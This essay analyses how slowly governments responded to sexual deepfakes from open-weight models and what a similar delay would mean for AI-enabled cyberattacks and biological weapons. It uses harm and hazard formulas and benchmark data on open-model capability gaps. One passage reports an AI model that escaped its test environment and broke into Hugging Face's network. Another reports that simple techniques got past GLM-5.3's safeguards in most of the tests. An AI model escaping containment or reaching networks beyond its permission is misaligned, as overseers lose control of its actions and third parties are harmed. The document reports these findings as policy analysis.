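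Bouchaud and Semenzin call the sexual share a lower bound, because they had not advertised the Spaces for that purpose. The figure could also be too high, because someone seeking sexual images may reword and resubmit a request after an error, which would count as a new request, while someone who wanted a background removed would probably give up sooner. Bouchaud and Semenzin also could not tell how many photos showed real people. Even half that share would be a serious problem for a site whose own policy forbids such content.

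Two days later, a US senator asked Hugging Face what review a Space went through before it became public, in a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026). The August update to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes a prototype that automatically finds Spaces capable of making these images. If an outside group could build this tool within days, Hugging Face can presumably check its own site.

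Meanwhile, developers had begun releasing open-weight video models. Kamachee and colleagues argue that a few image models caused most of the harm after 2022, because their developers had trained them on web data that included pornography, published the weights and added safeguards that users could easily remove. In 2025 they found the same pattern in video when they compared ten popular families of open-weight models. One family, from the Chinese company Alibaba, accounted for 62% of the pornographic search results for such models on Civitai and an archive of the site, compared with 41% of the other results. On Reddit the figures were 40% and 16%. Among videos on Civitai, however, its share was above 90% in both groups, so there it was the most popular model for pornographic and other videos alike.

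These figures cover all pornography, which Kamachee and colleagues use as a proxy for non-consensual pornography. They also cite more direct evidence of harm to children. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse material, reported that the number of realistic AI videos of child sexual abuse it discovered rose more than 260-fold between 2024 and 2025. An increase that large implies that it found very few in 2024, but the number clearly rose.

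Although the developers had seen what happened with images, most said little about preventing a repeat. None of the ten developers reported testing whether users could retrain the model to produce sexual content, which is how people usually adapt these models for abuse. Alibaba said it had filtered its training data but gave few details. Two of the ten sites that Mantzarlis tested on the first day of the EU ban appeared to send users' photos to another open-weight Alibaba model.

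Kamachee and colleagues do not think the repeat was inevitable. Their main evidence is Stable Diffusion 2.0, which Stability AI released in November 2022 after filtering adult content out of its training data. On Civitai they found 186 pornographic variants of the 2.x models and 37,075 of the older 1.x models, or 199 times as many. Most of that gap exists because the newer models were less popular, since the paper's ratios imply that they also had about 80 times fewer harmless variants. The ratio of pornographic to harmless variants was somewhat under half as high for the filtered models as for the older ones, which is still a worthwhile reduction.

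The filtering may have made the newer model unpopular, as some users complained that it could not produce nudity. It made the new model less useful for abuse but did little about the abuse already under way, because users could keep using the older model. Filtering the first release would have helped far more.

Kamachee and colleagues reply that obstacles to abuse help even if determined people can get around them. They cite research in which removing links to pirated material from search results increased legal sales by 11 to 14%, even though the pirated copies stayed online. The comparison seems reasonable for deepfakes, because many offenders are teenagers who may not look very hard for a tool. But someone who gives up on pirating a film can buy it, while a fake nude of a classmate has no legal substitute, so the size of the effect could be quite different. Nobody has run the equivalent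 study on nudify services.

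## How to turn a past delay into a forecast

Anyone who uses the slow response to sexual deepfakes to predict the response to AI-enabled cyberattacks or biological weapons is relying on an argument like this one:

1. Governments took years to respond to sexual deepfakes.
2. The causes of that delay were general and had little to do with the subject.
3. The same causes would delay the response to other misuse of AI.
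4. Harm accumulates during the delay.
5. Other misuse of AI will therefore do years of harm before governments stop it.

The conclusion needs all four premises, and each can hold to a greater or lesser degree. The length of the delay depends on which dates you measure between, some of its causes may be more general than others, and the harm that accumulates could be anything from slight to enormous.

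### One case, chosen because it was slow

Forecasters often start from a reference class, a set of similar past cases, and look at how those cases turned out before considering the details of the new one. Psychologist Daniel Kahneman tells the story behind the method in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023). While his team was writing a new curriculum, he learned from an expert's knowledge of other teams that his own had about a 40% chance of failing. He carried on anyway, "idiotically", as he later put it. Planners also adopted the method, and *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) examines its first use on a project, a tram line in Edinburgh.

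Kahneman's expert knew of many other teams, but sexual deepfakes are a single case. The dozens of jurisdictions that legislated aren't independent cases, because they faced the same tools and scandals, and later legislatures could copy earlier ones. Even for the same harm, the time to adoption ranged from 15 months in Virginia to more than seven years in Congress, so a forecast about a different harm should be at least that uncertain.

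It is also unclear which cases belong in the class, and Kahneman's advice on choosing a class was that "there isn't a single answer". Someone who groups AI-enabled attacks with deepfakes, because both can involve published models, will expect governments to take years to respond, while someone who groups them with terrorism will expect a quick response.

Another problem is that people study the deepfake response because it was slow. Geddes's *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* describes the general mistake of picking cases by their outcome and then drawing conclusions about what causes that outcome. When she retested three well-known studies in comparative politics on cases picked without regard to the outcome, the conclusions changed every time. Little gets written about misuse that a government stopped early, so a list of famous failures will make governments look slower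 than they are.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) has the same problem. Its three main historical cases are internet security, tobacco and the energy industry's knowledge of climate change, and in all three, late action harmed the public. It gives much less space to pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts, which went better. A fairer estimate would start with a list of misused technologies compiled without knowing how long each response took.

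Whether the response to deepfakes was slow depends on the comparison. It was slow compared with the response to Grok, but Congress took even longer to criminalise publishing real intimate images.

A single case can still be useful for purposes other than predicting the length of a delay. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics often object that the two technologies are too different, but Hatz argues that much of the analogy's value does not depend on similarity. A past case can supply concepts or a warning that a particular approach will not work.

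Governments recognised the danger of nuclear weapons almost at once, unlike that of deepfakes. Some physicists tried to keep fission research secret before anyone had built a bomb, and within a few years of the war the United Nations had a plan for international control. The Soviet Union rejected it, apparently because it would have preserved American dominance. A treaty to limit the spread of the weapons took two more decades. Getting rival powers to agree is harder than passing a domestic law, but the example shows that recognising a danger quickly does not guarantee a quick rule.

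### Which dates a forecast needs

An estimate of harm should count the delay until the harm falls. The date a law is signed is easier to identify, but using it assumes that the law works immediately. Nobody has shown that the total number of sexual deepfakes has fallen, so the delay from the first report to a proven reduction is almost nine years and still growing.

The start date is harder to carry over to other kinds of misuse. The first deepfake videos were terrible for the women in them, but governments could have responded then and still prevented most of the later abuse. With an engineered epidemic, the first successful misuse may be the disaster itself, so the delay has to be measured from when the capability becomes widely available. The closest equivalent for deepfakes is probably the release of Stable Diffusion in August 2022, which makes the American lag two years and nine months.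 The seven-year figure counts from the first misuse, so it doesn't carry over to biological weapons.

### Which causes would operate again

Some causes of the deepfake delay were specific to the subject, while others would affect almost any misuse of AI.

| What slowed the response to sexual deepfakes | Would it slow the response to AI-enabled attacks? |
|---|---|
| Recognition waited for a large scandal | Probably less, because security agencies look for threats in advance |
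| Many old laws covered only real photographs | No, because hacking and making biological weapons are already crimes |
| Section 230 protected platforms | Possibly, for sites that host models other people upload |
| Legislators and courts had to consider free speech | Yes, for rules about publishing models |
| Operators were anonymous or abroad | Yes |
| Nobody could recall published weights | Yes |

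The best argument that the delay would recur is that nobody can recall published model weights. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, expected people to keep misusing the image models already in circulation even if future models had robust safeguards. The February 2026 essay *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* applies the same reasoning to biological weapons and puts open-weight models only six to twelve months behind the best closed ones.

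In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide spread an "adaptation buffer", when society knows roughly what bad actors will soon be able to do and can prepare. The buffer can be short. Kamachee and colleagues recount that OpenAI released DALL-E 2, a closed image model with many safeguards, in April 2022, and that Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model, followed four months later. Even Virginia took almost four times as long to pass its deepfake law. A rule about releasing weights has to be in place before the release, so a legislature moving at normal speed would be too late unless it started early.

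The other reason to expect the same delay is that lawmakers tend to wait for victims, partly from inattention and partly on a principle that some people defend. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that a government needs a stronger justification to restrict an activity because of anticipated harm than because of demonstrated harm, particularly when the burden falls on companies that did not cause the harm themselves. That rule is reasonable for most products, but Bommasani and colleagues reply, in effect, that predictions also count as evidence, since nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know what it would do.

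There are three main arguments that the response to an attack would be different. One is that many people wanted deepfakes, whereas few want to start an epidemic. Kapoor and colleagues judged that, compared with what people could already do, open models add considerable risk for intimate imagery and little for finding software vulnerabilities. Their judgement on vulnerabilities dates from February 2024 and models have improved greatly since, but the difference in demand remains. The Knight Institute essay adds that a biological attack still requires materials, specialised equipment and practical skill.

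A contributor to the online discussion *Where are all the deepfakes* went further and took the small number of deepfakes that go viral as a sign that access to a dangerous technology leads to less harm than people predict. Sexual deepfakes are a poor example, because a fake nude can ruin a girl's year at school without going viral. They suggest that access is enough to cause harm when the motive is common. When the motive is rare, there will be fewer attempts, but the people who make them will be harder to deter.

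The second argument is that the dangerous acts are already crimes, which removes much of the delay in prosecuting attackers because no new offence is needed. But with deepfakes, the duties on companies took longest to introduce. Duties that prevent an attack matter much more than prosecution, which would come too late for the people killed in an epidemic.

Finally, states generally put security first, and they have often hurried to restrict technology. The Knight Institute essay describes how the US government imposed export controls on encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid the controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, a senator proposed making it a crime to distribute bomb-making information online, but the law that eventually passed was much narrower.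 Urgency led governments to act in these cases, but the rules they proposed or adopted were not always sound or lasting.

The essay also describes an underwhelming American record on resilience, meaning the ability to withstand and recover from attacks, and attributes it to veto points and procedure that built up over decades. Security fears would therefore probably shorten recognition, the longest stage for deepfakes, much more than lawmaking, so a seven-year wait for a first law after a serious attack is unlikely. A faster response would not help much with models that people have already downloaded.

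### When the harm is widespread and growing

The cost of a delay depends on what the harm does in the meantime. Suppose it affects many people and grows steadily. The total harm during the lag is then:

(r/g)(e^(gL) − 1)

Here r is the yearly rate of harm at the start of the lag, such as the number of victims per year, g is the rate at which that rate grows, and L is the length of the lag in years. The constant e is about 2.718. If harm doubles every year, g is about 0.693 and e^(gL) equals 2^L.

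If, for example, a harm starts at 1,000 victims a year and that rate doubles every year, a two-year lag produces about 4,300 victims and a seven-year lag about 183,000, which is 42 times as many. That ratio depends heavily on the growth rate but not on the starting number.

| Assumed growth per year | Total over seven years compared with two |
|---|---|
| None | 3.5 times |
| 10% | 4.5 times |
| 50% | 13 times |
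| 100% (doubling) | 42 times |

Yearly doubling was realistic for deepfakes at one point. A count of uploads to 35 websites suggests that the yearly pace about doubled between 2022 and 2023. Other measures rose faster. Kamachee and colleagues cite reports of child exploitation involving generative AI to the US clearing house, which rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024, though better detection and reporting may account for some of the increase. By 2025, visits to the leading nudify services were barely growing. Harm can't keep doubling because it eventually runs out of new offenders, so the 42-fold figure is best read as the effect of delay during a period of rapid growth.

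The formula also makes the disagreement over start dates less important. Measuring from 2022 instead of 2017 cuts the American lag by more than half, but if harm doubled every year throughout, about 85% of the total since 2017 would still fall after the 2022 start date. The early years matter mainly because a government that had acted then would have prevented the later harm.

### When the harm is a rare catastrophe

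An engineered epidemic or a crippling attack on a power grid may never happen, so the useful quantity is the chance that it happens before the response arrives. If the hazard rate is constant, the chance of at least one catastrophe during the lag is:

1 − e^(−hL)

Here h is the hazard rate, the chance per year that the catastrophe happens given that it has not happened yet, and L is again the lag in years. At a hazard rate of 2%, the world has about a 98% chance of avoiding the catastrophe in any one year. Multiplying the yearly chances over the L years and subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance of a catastrophe during the lag.

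If the chance of a catastrophe is a constant 2% a year, the total chance is 13% over seven years and 4% over two. Cutting the lag from seven years to two therefore reduces the risk to a bit under a third, whereas it reduces a harm that doubles every year 42-fold. The smaller reduction can still do more good, because lowering the chance of an epidemic that kills a million people by nine percentage points saves about 90,000 lives on average.

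The 2% is an assumption, and published estimates for epidemics are somewhat lower. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts gave a median estimate of 0.3% for the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, which a 2025 model then did. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers only lone attackers and estimates an increase of 0.15% to 1.0%, assuming that AI helps many more science graduates to make a pathogen. A yearly risk of 1.5% gives a 10% chance over seven years and a 3% chance over two. These figures are expert judgements, because there is no record of such attacks from which to calculate a rate.

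The hazard rate may also rise as models improve. If it starts at h and grows exponentially at rate g, the chance of a catastrophe over L years becomes 1 − e^(−(h/g)(e^(gL) − 1)). If the hazard rate starts at 0.5% a year and doubles yearly, that chance is about 60% over seven years and 2% over two.

That gap comes almost entirely from the last few years. The chance is 37% over six years, so the seventh year alone adds 23 points. If the hazard rate instead stopped growing after three years, at 4%, the seven-year chance would be 19%. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, a 2025 essay, suggests the rate may rise because a few early attacks with heavy media coverage could inspire others, as mass shootings do. Better defences would lower it.

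The hazard formula also shows why waiting for victims is dangerous here. With a hazard rate of 2% a year, there is a 92% chance that four years pass without a catastrophe. With a rate of 0.2%, the chance is 99%. A government therefore learns almost nothing from four quiet years about which rate it faces, although one is ten times the other. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) makes the same point about open-weight models, warning against taking the lack of catastrophic misuse so far as evidence of safety.

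### What remains after the rules

Both formulas stop counting when the response arrives, as if it ended the harm. With published weights it will not. Adding a term for the harm that continues gives this total for a widespread harm:

(r/g)[(e^(gL) − 1) + q(e^(gT) − e^(gL))]

T is the number of years of harm counted, and q is the harm that continues after the rules take effect, as a share of the harm that would have occurred without them. If q is 0, the rules end the harm, and if q is 1, they don't reduce it.

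Suppose harm doubles every year for seven years. If a response after two years ends the harm, the seven-year total is 42 times smaller than if the response comes only at the end. If a tenth of the harm continues after the early response, the total is only 8 times smaller, and if half continues, it is about 2 times smaller. A fast response that leaves most of the harm in place therefore reduces the total by a much smaller factor than the simple formula gives.

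For deepfakes, q varies by service. It was probably low for Grok's public replies, and it may have been about 1 for the three sites that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied, although the study's data end before the removal duty began. Removed models also tend to come back, and Kamachee and colleagues found a website that exists to preserve what Civitai takes down.

For a rare catastrophe, the chance over T years becomes:

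1 − e^(−(hL + k(T − L)))

Here k is the hazard rate after the rules. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and at 0.4% if AI companies then strengthened their safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. If these rates stay constant, the risk over seven years is 8.4% without the measures and 4.4% if they begin after two years. Nearly half of that 4.4% comes from the five years after the measures begin.

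The 0.4% is probably optimistic for a world with capable open-weight models. The experts' safeguards included keeping the leading models' weights private, and stronger safeguards at a company don't affect copies on other people's machines. Screening DNA orders would still work because it applies to the physical step, whatever model the buyer used. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls this adaptation, meaning reducing the harm from a capability that has already spread. Adaptation is the main way to lower k or q once the weights are public.

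### Three scenarios

Responses to deepfakes came at very different speeds, and the table applies the formulas to one example of each. The assumptions are the same as before, with the widespread harm starting at 1,000 victims a year. The figures leave out any harm that continues after the response.

| Scenario | Lag | Victims, if harm doubles yearly | Chance of catastrophe, constant 2% a year | Chance of catastrophe, 0.5% a year and doubling |
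|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 month | about 90 | 0.2% | 0.04% |
| Middle | 2 years 9 months | about 8,300 | 5% | 4% |
| Slow | 7 years 5 months | about 245,000 | 14% | 71% |

The fast scenario uses the delay in the Grok case, rounded up from 11 days to a month because the first fix was incomplete. It applies only under the same conditions. For example, it would apply to an attacker who used a closed model through an ordinary account, since the company could act the same day.

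In the middle scenario, the lag is the time from Stable Diffusion's release to the US federal law against sexual deepfakes, which is similar to South Korea's two and a half years from the first report. For other misuse, this scenario could plausibly begin with a frightening but limited incident when legislators already have a suitable bill, as the EU did after the Grok scandal. Without such a bill, the wait could easily be a year or two longer.

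The slow scenario, which runs from the first report of deepfakes to the creation of the federal crime, is most likely when the harm consists of many separate injuries to people without much political influence, and no single incident is large enough to force a vote. Thousands of small frauds and break-ins might fit that description, but a successful attack on a power grid would not. Such frauds and break-ins can also double every year, so the response may well be slowest for the misuse where delay multiplies the damage most.

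## What the same delay would mean for AI-enabled cyberattacks

On 4 May 2000 a computer worm called ILOVEYOU began to spread by email. It overloaded company email systems in many countries, and CBS News reported an estimate of up to $10 billion in damage. The suspect, a former student at a Philippine computer college named Onel de Guzman, acknowledged that he might have released the worm by accident. But the Philippines had no law specifically against computer crime.

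Philippine President Joseph Estrada signed an e-commerce law on 14 June, 41 days after the Love Bug worm appeared. *Philippine president signs e-commerce law* (Knowles, 2000) reported that it took effect immediately and that people who spread viruses could now go to prison for up to three years. The law did not cover earlier acts, so investigators had de Guzman charged with theft, under a law that traditionally covered credit card fraud. Officials dropped the charges in August, partly for lack of evidence and partly because the charges did not specifically concern hacking, according to Nextgov's *Love bug charges dropped* (2000).

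The 41 days make the Philippine Congress look faster than it was. Cutler (2000), in *Philippines / Cyber Law*, reported that the e-commerce bill had been introduced four years earlier. The worm prompted legislators to finish it, much as the Grok scandal prompted EU legislators to add a ban to a package they were already negotiating. Without a bill in progress, the Philippines would probably have taken much longer.

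### Which rules are missing

The legal gap that freed de Guzman has mostly closed, because most countries have since made hacking a crime. Even in 2000, experts in Computerworld's *Cyber Laws Emerge, but Slowly* (2000) pointed to laws against fraud and trespass that many countries already had. Someone who breaks into a hospital's network with the help of an AI model commits the same offence as someone who does it without one.

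Legislatures have done much less to regulate whether developers may publish the weights of models that can carry out serious attacks, or how quickly organisations must fix weaknesses in their own systems. A rule on publishing weights has the same flaw as the Philippine law, because it can't undo the release of weights that are already public.

Existing rules fit closed models better than open ones. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed models for cyber risk, but it reportedly leaves out open ones. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) describes a similar gap in the EU's AI Act, which exempts free and open-source models from most duties unless they pose a "systemic risk". Under a strict definition of open source, most open-weight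 models would not qualify for the exemption because their developers keep the training data private, and the full duties might discourage their release, while a loose definition might let some very capable models escape scrutiny. Duties to protect unreleased weights from theft, or to monitor a model after release, do little once anyone can download it.

### What the models could do by 2026

AI-run attacks have already happened. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) lists three cases. In autumn 2025, the AI company Anthropic reported a large espionage campaign that AI had conducted almost entirely by itself. In July 2026, an AI model escaped its test environment and broke into the network of Hugging Face, the model-hosting site. By mid-August 2026, suspected Chinese actors had reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country. Booz Allen,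 a defence contractor, has an interest in selling protection, but other organisations had already reported these incidents.

The July case isn't comparable to deepfakes, because it appears to have been a failure to control a model, not a person's misuse of one. Hacking laws may also fit it badly, because they mostly punish people who intend to break in.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*. Instead of releasing it to the public, Anthropic gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic restricted the model before the harm it was trying to prevent had happened, and it could do so without legislation because it controlled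 the running model.

Some people thought Anthropic was exaggerating the cyber capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model and reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that it had improved significantly on simulated attacks with many steps. The research organisation Epoch AI then reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), treating finding a flaw and building a working attack on it as separate skills.

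There was strong evidence of AI models' ability to build attacks. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

The evidence on finding flaws was more ambiguous. Across 21 organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million of free use, so much of the rise may reflect people searching more. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited piece of software that its maintainers had already checked with several AI scanners, and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that defenders would need to patch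 much faster if such models became widely available.

### How long a restriction lasts

A restriction on a closed model works until someone publishes the weights of a model that is about as good. Several groups have measured how long that takes.

| Source | What they compared | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | cyber skills, open models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
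| AISI | cyber skills, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | cyber skills, GLM-5.3, 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | general ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Raschka | general ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

The most detailed of these is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. AISI gave each model 70 short security tasks and then simulated networks to attack. One of these attacks had 32 steps, and AISI estimated it would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and one from nearly seven months earlier on the simulated networks. AISI gives the network result less weight because it used only a few networks, and none had defenders who fought back.

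AISI warned that open models might not repeat the jump that Mythos Preview had made in April. Z.ai released a stronger model, GLM-5.3, in August. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai spent two weeks on safety evaluation with vetted security partners before publishing the weights under a licence that lets almost anyone use them. Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived". If so, the head start lasted less than five months.

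Other measurements suggest that GLM-5.3 had not quite caught up. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put it level with closed models from six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 was released in August, so that means January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)).

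The open models' safeguards did not make up for any of this. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of Fasano and colleagues' simulated tests, but never worked against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so that comparison needs some caution, but AISI, which sells no models, also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of GLM-5.2. The open models were also cheaper. One long simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

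Open models trail closed ones by less in general ability than in cyber skills. Epoch AI put the general gap at an average of four months in the first part of 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the gap grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. These figures compare only publicly released models, and companies may have had equally strong private models earlier.

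For cyberattacks, four to seven months is the most useful range, which is well under the 15 months that even Virginia's deepfake law took.

### Where the time would go

The five stages of response lag look quite different for cyberattacks.

| Stage | What shortens it | What lengthens it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | victims lose money, and agencies test models in advance | companies may hide attacks |
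| Legislative | attacks are already crimes | disputes over who may release what |
| Implementation | a developer can simply not publish a model | many organisations are slow to update their systems |
| Enforcement | closed-model companies can ban a user at once | attackers are hard to identify, and some live in safe havens |
| Effect | defenders can use the same models | old flaws and copied weights remain |

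Recognition has been a short stage for AI-enabled cyberattacks, though it was the longest stage for deepfakes in Virginia and possibly in Congress. AISI has tracked AI models' cyber skills since 2023, about two years before the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported. In June 2026, leaders of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI models were only months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

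The victims are also different. A company locked out of its files loses money the same day, and it has lawyers, probably an insurer, and access to legislators. The schoolgirls whose classmates made fake nudes of them had none of these. But a company also has reasons to pay a ransom quietly, because news of the attack could scare off customers. Governments therefore see only some of the attacks unless the law makes victims report them, and requiring reports is one of the easier ways to help governments recognize the problem sooner.

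Recognizing the danger did not quickly lead to rules. Axios reported that infighting in Washington and confusion across the industry about how to measure AI risk were slowing preparations. At the time, the administration was still debating how Anthropic should release its next models. Agreement that a model is dangerous can make legislating harder, because people can still disagree about whether to restrict it or get it to defenders faster.

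A developer can comply with a ban on releasing a model by withholding it, but a duty to fix weaknesses could take years to carry out. SecureWorld's *Alert* quotes a security specialist who expects the worst effects on industrial equipment and connected devices such as cameras and heating controls, which their owners rarely update and sometimes don't know they have. The Next Web also quotes an expert named Papadatos, who points out that hospitals, unlike ransomware gangs, which lock up victims' files and demand payment, can't change tactics in a week. Booz Allen wants critical infrastructure to face binding deadlines, which would help only if the operators had the money and staff to meet them.

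Enforcement is likely to be as slow as it was against nudify services, because police again have to find the attacker and then gain jurisdiction over them. De Gregorio points out that attackers who use an open-weight model are harder to find, because they can disable the features meant to trace its use. Many ransomware gangs work from countries that will not extradite them. When the attacker is a government, police usually have nobody they can arrest. *Public Safety*, an earlier report by NTIA, a US agency that advises on telecommunications policy, raised the possibility that open models would lead to more attacks than law enforcement could handle.

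### Attackers and defenders with the same models

Defenders can reduce the harm from AI-enabled cyberattacks by fixing the weaknesses that attackers would use, even if the model stays available and nobody arrests the attacker. This is the biggest difference from sexual deepfakes, because nobody can fix a woman's photograph so that it can't be used to make one.

Preparing in time is difficult, though. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as the time defenders have to prepare. Project Glasswing was an attempt to use that time, and its participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But after a flaw is found, the software's maker still has to write a fix and every user has to install it.

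A published fix also shows attackers what was wrong. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could exploit flaws in Firefox after the browser's maker had published the fixes but before users had received them. So a burst of newly discovered flaws may increase the danger for a while if makers publish fixes faster than they deliver them. Automatic updates reduce this problem, but plenty of equipment doesn't have them. In *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, Chmura (April 2026) predicted that attackers would increasingly use known but unpatched flaws in widely used software.

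Restricting the best closed models also keeps them from most defenders. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that the United States regulated access to frontier models just as attackers gained open models they could run without monitoring. He expects a black market in access to such models, like the existing markets for malware and stolen passwords. His criticism is fair for small companies, but the organisations in Project Glasswing did get access, and they maintain software that everyone else uses.

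Open models help defenders too. NTIA noted that an organisation can run one on its sensitive data without sending the data to another company, and Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the intrusion in July.

Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, makes the most careful case for calm. A few weeks earlier, he had written that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April, because GLM-5.3 had been out for more than a month with little public sign of change. He thought incidents would have increased, but as an acceleration rather than a sudden new level of risk. Then a wave of disclosures of critical vulnerabilities, which people called "Black October", made him nervous. He largely stands by his view but now thinks "fine" understates the expense and hard work ahead.

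The wave of disclosed vulnerabilities is ambiguous evidence, because each one is a flaw that somebody reported, often so that it could be fixed. Lambert takes reports of overworked security teams as a sign that the system is working. The number of successful attacks would be better evidence, but victims often keep them quiet. A month or two after a model's release is also too soon to judge. Judged that early, Reddit's ban on its deepfake forum in February 2018 would have looked like the end of the problem.

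### Three months, two years or seven years

A delay matters more when the technology is changing quickly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025 and is now up to 27 hours for the best public models.

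Seven years is 84 months, long enough for about 23 doublings at that pace. This shows how much could change during the delay, but it makes no sense as a forecast of what models will be able to do, because doubling 27 hours 23 times gives more than 25,000 years of non-stop work.

The doubling time seems reasonably well established. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. That would still mean 21 to 26 doublings in seven years. The task lengths were less reliable, and one plausible error could more than double or halve them.

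The benchmark may overstate how well AI does real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task lengths were 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations had predicted. Like other real work, cyberattacks are messy, so attackers' abilities may also grow more slowly than the benchmark suggests.

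| Response lag | Doublings at METR's pace | How many times open models could close a gap of 4 to 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.8 | none |
| 2 years | 6.7 | 3 to 6 |
| 7 years | 23 | 12 to 21 |

If the response took three months, a rule on releasing weights would probably take effect before anyone published a model as capable as the restricted one. Only the Philippines passed a deepfake law that quickly, and only because its bill was already four years old. In practice, a three-month response would have to come from governments using existing powers, as most did against Grok, or from the developers themselves. Three months would give the largest software makers time to fix their most serious flaws, but not every hospital would have time to install the fixes. Even three months would be too long if the gap in cyber ability shrank to 64 days, which is how far Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed in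 general ability.

If a rule took two years, attackers would have had an open equivalent of a model like Mythos Preview for about 17 to 20 months by the time it applied. The rule could still cover later and stronger models, which might be reason enough to pass it. The same delay would do less damage to rules on defence, because people keep using old software and equipment for years, and a duty to fix them would prevent attacks whenever it began. A government that has missed its chance to control one release should therefore put more of its effort into defence. The harm from waiting would mostly be lost money, stolen data and interrupted services, though interrupting a hospital's services can kill patients.

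Over seven years, open models could catch up with the latest closed models a dozen times or more, so a release rule written around the first dangerous model would be badly out of date. But some response would probably come sooner, because banks and software companies would pay for better defences long before a legislature acted.

The organisations that might wait seven years are those that can't pay, such as small firms, local hospitals and the owners of equipment that nobody updates. Each attack on them may be too small to become a focusing event.

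## What the same delay would mean for AI-enabled biological weapons

An engineered epidemic would force governments to act at once, unlike a cyberattack on one small firm or hospital. But there may be no smaller attacks beforehand to prompt governments to act in time.

Biological weapons have been illegal for decades. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, forbids governments to develop, produce or stockpile them, and national criminal laws apply to individuals. The gaps are in the rules that apply before a weapon exists, on publishing the weights of AI models that could help someone make one, selling synthetic DNA and overseeing laboratories.

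### Quick laws after incidents, slow ones without

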